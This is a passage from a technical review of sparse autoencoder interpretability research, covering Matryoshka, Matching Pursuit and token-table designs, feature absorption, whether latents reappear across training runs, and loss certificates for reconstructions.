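Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each level's error a weight $\beta_m$, hoping that the two faults would cancel. In a synthetic test with one parent and three children, a very high weight on the inner level caused hedging and a weight of zero caused absorption. At a weight of 0.25 the latents were almost exactly right.

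In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had five levels, and each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, the SAE beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on probing and splitting, and still had little absorption. It didn't eliminate hedging or absorption. A single weight can't balance every parent-child pair, probably because the amount of hedging depends on how often the parent and child occur together. One suggested improvement is to learn a separate weight for each latent.

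### A conflicting ranking

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using their own settings, and Matryoshka came last. Their similarity score uses the closest match for each feature, so several features can share the same match.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
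| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The different score may explain part of the conflict, but training details probably affect the rankings as well. In the original benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs did worse at low L0 because many latents almost never fired. The researchers had reduced this problem by reviving these latents separately at each level, and they had also tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data.

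TopK, which the original comparison left out, was best on both measures here. So better reconstruction doesn't always mean worse directions, and a design that trains better can improve both. However, these figures don't measure firing, where TopK's fixed number of active latents could be a disadvantage.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder calculates every latent's value from the original activation in one step. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$, and repeats two steps:

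$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\,d_j.$$

At each step, a matching pursuit encoder picks the latent whose direction $d_j$ best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, then subtracts that latent's contribution from it. If every direction has length 1, the reconstruction error never rises from one step to the next.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design for hierarchies in which concepts at different levels have directions at right angles, while those at the same level may overlap. Subtracting a chosen direction leaves a remainder at right angles to it, so the next direction chosen tends to come from another level. On synthetic trees, the learned directions reproduced this pattern of right angles and overlap better than those of existing designs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

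That comparison was about directions, but a latent with the right direction can still fail to fire. Suppose the dictionary has $p$ for "starts with S" and the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ for "short". On "short", the merged latent has a value of 1.41 and the S latent a value of 1, so the merged latent is selected first. This leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the S latent does not fire. An ordinary encoder has to learn this exception by subtracting $c$, whereas here the order of selection produces it automatically.

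Tests on a language model fit this reasoning. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance at both L0 values, but it had much more absorption than BatchTopK and did worse on probing, with either one latent or 16. Each selection takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, so training took up to about a day instead of two hours.

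### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

*SynthSAEBench* provides the clearest evidence of a fault. It reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, so the features' directions overlapped more. Explained variance fell for every other design, as expected, but rose for Matching Pursuit even though its directions and firings got worse.

A rough calculation suggests why. Once the procedure has subtracted the features it has latents for, the remainder consists mostly of features without latents. The procedure can still select more latents, so it picks the one whose direction happens to overlap most with the remainder, even though that latent's feature is absent. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the remainder, so subtracting it removes 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the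 squared error. In 256 dimensions, the best similarity is about 0.23, and subtracting that direction removes about 5%.

Each latent chosen this way fires unexpectedly but improves the reconstruction. An ordinary encoder is less able to do this because it can't choose latents to fit the part of the input that the others haven't reconstructed. Its simplicity makes its reconstructions worse but may also make these unexpected firings less common.

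A deeper hierarchy didn't seem to change how the designs compared. With trees of six levels instead of three, Matching Pursuit still had the best explained variance but poor latents, and Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents.

### What separate thresholds change

JumpReLU's separate thresholds have the biggest advantage over BatchTopK's single one when some features are much stronger than others. Suppose a strong feature gives its latent a value of 10, with interference of up to 2 when the feature is absent. A faint feature gives its own latent a value of 1.5, with interference of up to 0.5. A shared threshold of 1 lets the first latent fire on interference, and a shared threshold of 2.5 keeps the second from firing at all. With separate thresholds of 2.5 and 1, each latent fires when its feature is present and not otherwise.

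This made little difference on SynthSAEBench, where the two designs had almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. One reason may be that the average strengths of the benchmark's features range only from 4 to 5, so a single threshold suits most of them. The range may be wider in language models.

Changing the threshold also can't correct errors in the reading it is applied to. If absorption has reduced the "starts with S" latent's reading on "short" to zero, lowering the threshold to just above zero won't make it fire. If a latent's direction mixes two features whose strengths vary, no threshold will reliably separate them. When the researchers made feature strengths vary much more between inputs, F1 scores fell for every design because weak occurrences became hard to tell from interference.

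### Units with several directions

All of these designs give each latent one direction. If the months lie on a circle, that is a poor fit. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, only one latent may fire, and the error may be at most 0.1. Each latent then covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the SAE needs 32 of them, and halving the allowed error doubles that number. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature that needs $d$ dimensions when only $k < d$ latents may fire. The number of latents $N$ satisfies

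$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the feature's strength, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $C$ is a constant.

One alternative replaces single latents with groups of directions. The SAE selects a fixed number of groups, and every direction in a selected group can contribute. A further penalty discourages groups from using more directions than they need. A group's firing shows that the general concept is present, and the values inside the group show which member of that concept it is.

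In Mistral-7B, 77 ordinary latents and 8 groups responded to month names. The 12 main latents accounted for 28% of the latents' total activation, while the two main groups accounted for 67% of the groups' total. In the largest group, the average positions of the 12 months formed a ring in calendar order.

The design reduced absorption for families such as months and countries but made reconstruction less accurate. It also relies on such families sharing a small space. If a group contained several unrelated one-dimensional features, the group's firing wouldn't show which of them was present, and someone would have to disentangle the values inside the group.

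### Keeping the latents that affect predictions

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find general latents that remain useful when training starts again. They scored each latent $j$ in the smallest level by how much it could affect the model's predictions:

$$A_j = \text{99th percentile over tokens of } \left| a_j \,(g \cdot d_j) \right|.$$

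Here $a_j$ is the latent's value and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. The product estimates how much the loss would change without that latent's contribution.

The researchers kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the total score, froze the encoder directions of those latents, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections, and the researchers used these as a fixed core in new SAEs. When they used a random core of the same size instead, training pushed its activity toward zero, so the selected directions were useful.

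The new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on the RAVEL editing test, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

In the main version, the limit on active latents didn't apply to the core. This exemption removes much of the reason for absorption, since silencing a core latent no longer frees a place for another. It also makes comparisons at the same nominal L0 unfair. A second version applied the limit to all latents and showed similar trends, which suggests that the exemption isn't the whole explanation. Freezing the encoder directions may also help, because a core latent can't then learn new exceptions by changing its encoder direction. Its threshold and decoder direction can still change, though, so it may behave differently in different SAEs.

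### A separate table for tokens

The token table of Dooms and Wilhelm addresses latents that do little more than identify the current word. The SAE's reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + T(\text{token}),$$

where $T$ looks up one learned vector for each token. The vectors start out as the activations that the model produces for each token alone. The latents then have to account only for what the context adds.

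The SAEs that gave the table's gain in sparsity on GPT-2 small also trained faster, reaching the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times sooner. In Pythia-1.4B, with 50 active latents, the design also reduced the increase in loss after splicing, measured as a share of the original loss, from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The researchers trained these SAEs only briefly, so longer training might change the gap.

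Part of this gain comes from leaving the table out of L0, even though it adds a whole vector at every token. That may be reasonable for someone interested in what the context contributes, but the latents alone no longer describe the activation.

A little evidence suggests that the latents themselves improved. In a blind rating of 20 latents from each SAE, the average consistency score rose from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5 for TopK, and the complexity score rose from 1.7 to 3.0. With ReLU, complexity also rose, but consistency fell from 3.6 to 3.4. These samples are too small to establish that the latents fire more accurately, and nobody measured precision or recall.

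### Can one design improve both?

On synthetic data, an SAE can fire almost as accurately as a supervised probe. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude raised the best F1 score on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the probes. The direction score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Claude started from a Matryoshka SAE and combined several changes, such as beginning training with a higher L0 and gradually lowering it.

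The most interesting change was a second encoder pass to correct the first. The SAE runs the encoder again on the reconstruction error, adds 0.3 times the result to the latents' values, and then selects the active latents.

Suppose a feature of strength 5 is present, and its direction overlaps by 0.15 with the direction of an absent feature. The absent feature's latent then gets a false value of 0.75. If both latents fire, the reconstruction contains too much of the absent feature, so the second pass gives that feature's latent a reading of −0.75. The correction lowers the false value to about 0.53 but the true value only to 4.97, which makes the two easier to separate.

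A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, explained variance rose but the latents no longer tracked the true features well, much as in Matching Pursuit. Using the error to check the first estimate seems to help, but continuing to use it to improve the fit leads back to overfitting.

The same project shows that accurate firing doesn't guarantee accurate directions. When the researcher gave a decoder with 4,096 latents the features' true firings and trained it to reconstruct the activations, its direction score was only about 0.87. The decoder still hedges even with the correct firings. Exceeding that score would probably require a different reconstruction loss.

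These gains haven't carried over to language models so far. A correction weight of 0.3 broke the language model SAEs, and with smaller weights any benefit was too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. Claude had also optimised its changes for a single synthetic dataset, and the researcher suspects that some of the improvement is specific to that dataset.

No design has yet been shown to improve both reconstruction and how accurately latents fire on a language model, though the token table comes closest. The two goals needn't conflict if the features are linear and the SAE has enough latents and a suitable L0, as in the model with 50 features. They do conflict when the SAE has too few latents, because of hedging, or when the features form hierarchies, because of absorption.

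*SynthSAEBench* argues that its results show a problem with SAEs themselves, since they fail even when every feature is a direction. That is a fair conclusion for the faults it reproduces, but none of the benchmark's features lies on a circle, so an SAE with a perfect score might still split the months into a dozen latents.

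## Do different sparse autoencoders find the same units?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn roughly the same latents if those latents reflect properties of the model rather than of the training run. Otherwise, a latent labeled in one SAE may have no counterpart in the other.

Testing whether two autoencoders find the same units requires a rule for when two latents match. Most researchers compare decoder directions and count a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. Unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close by chance. But a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. The tilted latent in the two-feature example was 32 degrees off its feature and would count as a match for it. Even the merged latent for "short" would just count as a match for "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.707.

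### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

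Two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared only 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

Latents without a match can still have good labels, so a high interpretability score doesn't mean that another run would find the same latent. One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

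Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Google DeepMind also told them that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, so agreement among those SAEs is weaker evidence than it would be if their seeds differed.

### Which latents fail to reappear?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none.

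The unstable latents fired less often, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) also found that rarer latents were less stable in Pythia-160M, where the average similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent.

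Latents that change from run to run may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions together covered much the same region of the activation space in each run. This would be expected if some concepts need several dimensions, as months seem to. Many different pairs of directions span the same plane, so each run can produce a different pair. In a synthetic test with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane, the ordinary ones reappeared almost every time and the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

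The latents that seem most important can be among the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run.

The cause is a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variance in that layer, because a few activations are enormous. A TopK SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Both give the same error, so different runs learn different sets of latents. If one latent is removed from a set, the other components no longer cancel, which makes that latent look important.

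Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, because the partly aligned latents need larger values and are therefore penalized more. Removing the dominant direction before training also helped a lot. But across the whole dictionary, the share of latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

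### Does more training data help?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Many benchmark scores levelled off early. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, "loss recovered" was 99.3% after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, and the interpretability score rose only from 0.70 to 0.71.

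The latents themselves took much longer to settle. The table compares each Gemma SAE with its 500-million-token counterpart, using Paulo and Belrose's criteria.

| Design | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Same partner, and both similarities at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
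| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Having the same partner is a weak test. In one such pair, the first latent fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting and code. In two of the three example pairs, both latents also have the same position in their dictionaries (number 2,782, for instance). This would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement in the table comes from those weights rather than from the data.

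The levelling-off is partly due to the benchmarks, several of which barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. And 100% isn't a realistic target for the last column, because fully trained SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% to 42% of their latents in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will converge with more data if, among other conditions, the loss has only one best dictionary and training finds it. The experiments with different seeds give reason to doubt at least one of those two conditions.

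### When are two latents the same?

All these figures come from comparing directions, but two latents with the same direction can fire on different tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: the similarity of the latents' decoder directions, of their firings, and of the effects of removing each latent on the model's output. To compare firings, the paper multiplies the two latents' values at each token, averages the products, and divides by the product of the two latents' root-mean-square values. The result is 1 if the values are always in proportion and 0 if the latents never fire together.

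They prove that two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles. An example of the first case would be one latent for lowercase words starting with L and another for capitalised ones.

In absorption, the "starts with S" latent stops firing on "short" but keeps exactly the right decoder direction. Comparing decoder directions would therefore not distinguish it from a latent that fires on every S-word.

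Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. They give each latent a weight based on its average squared value, then use optimal transport to distribute the weights of one SAE's latents over the latents of the other, preferring pairs that fire together. In the four-feature experiment, the parent's latent missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences, which the child's latent took over. This method would match about 80% of a correct parent latent's weight to the faulty parent latent and 20% to the child's latent.

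The results of comparing two SAEs needn't be symmetrical. In a small model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a latent for words like "mom" and "dad". The method matched 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The results also depend on the text, as the same SAEs differed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals.

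Latents with similar directions don't necessarily have similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched latents from different runs change the output of the vision model DINOv2 in the same way. A larger share of pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

### What does a larger SAE add?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to argue that even a large SAE does not find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be divided further. Researchers had once hoped that a large enough SAE would find one.

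A method called stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding a latent to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. In GPT-2, a similarity of about 0.7 to the closest latent in the smaller SAE roughly separated the two cases.

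Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these fired on "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than usual and the larger SAE's was 13% higher, so the smaller SAE was evidently missing some information.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active latent. Training for sparsity therefore favours learning the combinations when an SAE has room for all nine.

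To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It represented 49,152 latents using 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

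Absorption would produce the "capital E" part, just as the latent for "short" contained some of "starts with S". But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest could include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model might also have a separate Einstein feature that happens to lie close to "scientist" and "Germany". The decomposition shows that the latent's direction overlaps with others, but it doesn't show that the model represents Einstein by combining those parts.

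### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues think a canonical set may exist after all. They call its members atomic features and assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them.

They first prove that such a set would be hard to replace. If all combinations of $K$ features occur, with freely varying strengths, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$ active latents. The "blue square" dictionary can use fewer than $K$ because colours exclude one another and strengths are fixed in that example. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, a single "blue square" direction can fit only one ratio between them.

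Their theorem that even an SAE with too few latents recovers the most common features is what they call the recovery principle. The list of recovered features should get longer as the dictionary grows. Let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ occurs, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all the features after the $m$ most common. For some constant $C$, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature with

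$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The guarantee is rather weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the guaranteed list grows only with $\sqrt{m}$. A dictionary 32 times larger would have a guaranteed list less than six times as long. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

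- **Many latents in a small SAE should persist in all larger ones.** About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072.
- **SAEs trained on different text should share latents for features common in both.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
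- **Large enough SAEs should recover both general and specific features.** In tests on word beginnings, places and species, average F1 scores at every level of the hierarchy were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. One large SAE had separate latents for food, potatoes and hash browns.

One explanation is that mixed latents are "molecules", which combine several atomic features and should split apart as the SAE grows, provided enough latents can fire. For example, one latent in a 4,096-latent SAE fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

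### How far do the two sides conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions.

| Study | What differs between the SAEs | Rule for a match | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Same partner, encoder and decoder both at least 0.7 | 30–42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | Any decoder direction at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Leask and colleagues | Size (768 and 1,536 latents) | Any decoder direction at least 0.7 | 57% of the larger SAE |
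| Peng and colleagues | Size (4,096 and larger) | One-to-one, decoder at least 0.7 | About 70% of the smallest SAE |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | One-to-one, decoder at least 0.7 | 26–59% |

Leask and colleagues look for latents in the larger SAE that are new relative to the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues check which of the smaller SAE's latents reappear in the larger one. A small SAE can be badly incomplete even if all of its latents reappear, and the recovery principle predicts that it will be.

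Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents, but the number of shared latents can still grow. For example, if a dictionary grew fourfold while the shared fraction fell from 42% to 30%, the number of shared latents would nearly triple. Most of the evidence on both sides fits the view that different SAEs consistently find the common features but vary in which rare ones they find. This includes the synthetic tests in which SAEs recovered mainly the common features.

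Researchers disagree about whether latents in large SAEs are simple or compound, and each side has a decomposition that supports its view. Leask and colleagues broke a large SAE's latents into parts that resembled a small SAE's latents, while Peng and colleagues broke a small SAE's latents into those of a large one. Both decompositions worked, which suggests that a sparse decomposition can't by itself show which set of latents is more basic.

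Sparsity settings may explain some of this. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching study had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every size from 768 to 98,304 latents, whereas Peng and colleagues let 32 latents fire in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest. Under their theory, compounds like "Einstein" should appear when a large dictionary has a tight limit on how many latents can fire.

But loosening the sparsity limit doesn't make runs agree more. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap at higher $k$, and in the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. So there is no evidence yet that the change Peng and colleagues propose would also remove the dependence on the seed.

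The models differ too. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector, whereas the other studies in the table used activations at individual tokens. Many latents in SAEs trained on token activations fire on particular words or word fragments, and a text's embedding may contain much less information about these. A fairer test would repeat the meta-SAE experiment on a language model, using SAEs whose L0 rises with their size.

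### Why agreement isn't proof

In synthetic data, runs that agree tend to be right. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods across 16 synthetic settings. Agreement across runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery for the true directions and 0.99 for the latents' values. The paper's own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, did best on both, so a poor encoder may cause some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs.

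However, the features in those settings occurred independently. Hedging requires correlated features and absorption requires a hierarchy, so the data ruled out two main reasons why every run might make the same mistake.

Different runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but those directions needn't correspond to concepts. In sparse autoencoders, an L1 penalty shrinks the latents' values in every run, so the runs could agree perfectly on values that are too small. Too low an L0 similarly distorts the directions, because mixing correlated features lowers the error whatever the seed.

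Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 synthetic features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good candidates for the same feature, plus extra latents that didn't correspond to any particular feature.

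Stability is still evidence that a latent isn't an accident of its starting weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automated labels could still score well. But even a latent that reappears in 95 other runs may have exceptions that its label doesn't mention, because absorption lowers the loss in every run.

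## What can be concluded when a latent fires?

Suppose a latent labelled "Canada" fires on a token while a language model answers a question about Ottawa. A researcher might conclude that the text is related to Canada, that the SAE has captured what the model represents at that token, or that the model is using the concept of Canada to produce its answer, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

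| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fits its label | One latent and its description | Precision and recall, tested on firings of every strength and on text chosen because the label applies |
| The dictionary preserves the activation | All the latents together | Explained variance, and the model's predictions with the reconstruction in place |
| The model uses the direction | One direction and the layers after it | The effect of changing the latent's value, compared with changes along other directions |

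### Evidence for one claim can leave the others open

A latent can fit its label even if the model never uses it. This happens with latents for single words in randomly initialised models, and it can also happen in a trained model. Suppose the later layers depend only on an activation's component along some direction $u$, and the "Canada" latent's direction is perpendicular to $u$. The latent could fire on every mention of Canada and nowhere else, yet removing it would not affect the output.

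A model can also use a direction that has no good label, such as Gemma's latent for producing words about reputation. A dictionary made of the model's own coordinates preserves every activation perfectly, though few of those coordinates have a clear meaning. A single latent can be accurate even in an SAE that loses half of everything else.

Tests of whether the model uses a latent's direction need care, because removing a latent can change the output even if nothing in the model depends on that direction in particular. Most directions overlap at least slightly with one that the model uses. If the "Canada" latent has a value of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction $u$ that the model uses, removing the latent lowers the component along $u$ by 1.5. The test on "short" in Gemma was convincing because ablating other latents, or ablating latent 1085 without its "starts with S" component,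 had little effect.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAE's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, and that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The part that no linear function could predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, so a bigger dictionary may not remove it.

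These errors damage the model's predictions, but they may not need a special explanation. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 activations with their reconstructions changed the model's predictions at least twice as much as moving the activations the same distance in random directions. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction mostly points where they vary little, so this is a weak baseline. Lee and Heimersheim used a better-matched baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), and the errors no longer seemed unusually harmful.

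### Why circuit studies carry an error term

A circuit is a set of model parts that together produce a particular behaviour. To trace one through latents, researchers insert SAEs at many layers at once, and the SAEs' errors would build up from layer to layer without a correction. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, placed an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. On their prompts, the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% near the end.

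They therefore calculate $e$ on the original input, hold it fixed and add it back to the reconstruction. The model then behaves exactly as before until someone changes a latent. If latent $j$ goes from $a_j$ to a new value $\alpha$, the activation becomes

$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - a_j)\,d_j + e = x + (\alpha - a_j)\,d_j.$$

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the same procedure to change what a model writes. Because all the other latents cancel out, a successful edit is evidence about only one direction. It doesn't show that the dictionary preserves the activation, since an SAE that explained only 10% of the variance could still produce a successful edit.

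The error term can also contain part of a concept. Suppose the model represents a concept at strength 5, but its latent fires at only 4 because of shrinkage. Setting the latent to zero leaves a strength of 1 in $e$, so the test underestimates how much the concept matters. If a concept has no latent at all, even an important one, a circuit made of latents will omit it.

### A certificate for the reconstruction

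Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the splicing test into a certificate, which is a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's average loss, calculated using the SAE. If the reconstruction is poor, the limit is too high to be informative.

They first run about 2.24 million tokens through the SAE and record the pool of latents that fire. On separate text, they then measure three quantities:

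- $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss after splicing when only latents in the pool may fire.
- $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss when the ordinary reconstruction replaces the activation.
- $\eta$ is the share of text sequences that need a latent outside the pool.

The original model's loss then satisfies

$$L_{\text{model}} \le L_{\text{pool}} + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. (To make sure there is a maximum, the method averages the model's predictions with a uniform guess.) The certificate adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of sequences grows.

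The guarantee holds with a chosen probability for new text from the same source. It requires that the model and SAE be fixed and that the sequences be sampled independently. In these experiments, each sequence was 32 tokens of web text. The certificate counts as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The model's actual loss was 5.29 bits.

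| Layer of Llama-3-8B | $\epsilon$, in bits | Same top prediction as the original | Certificate with unlimited text, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 50% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67% | 7.17 |

The researchers could not have certified the SAEs they tested at layers 4 to 16, however much text they used. SAEs at later layers reconstructed the activations better, and the layers after them amplified the remaining error less. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 small. The researchers kept only the 64 largest latent values in every SAE, whether or not it had been trained that way, so this change may have caused some of the damage.

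An SAE can pass even when splicing it in makes the model's predictions much worse. If splicing raises the loss by $\epsilon$, $L_{\text{pool}}$ already includes that increase and the formula adds it again, so the best possible certificate is about $L_{\text{model}} + 2\epsilon$. For Llama-3-8B, this stays below 16.97 bits until $\epsilon$ reaches about 5.8 bits. At that point, the typical probability of the correct token, after averaging with the uniform guess, has fallen by a factor of more than 50. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original's 64% of the time.

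Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to average predictions and exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents. In one experiment, they randomly reassigned the same latent values to different latents, which greatly increased the loss gap. The particular directions therefore matter, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to this reassignment.

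### Do the same latents matter from one example to the next?

A latent that affects the output on one input may have no effect on another input of the same kind. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the right answer and kept the top 10% of the scored latents. They defined the task's circuit as the latents they kept in at least half of the examples.

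Consistency is the share of an example's own list that the task's circuit covers. Specificity compares the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table gives averages for Gemma-2-2B.

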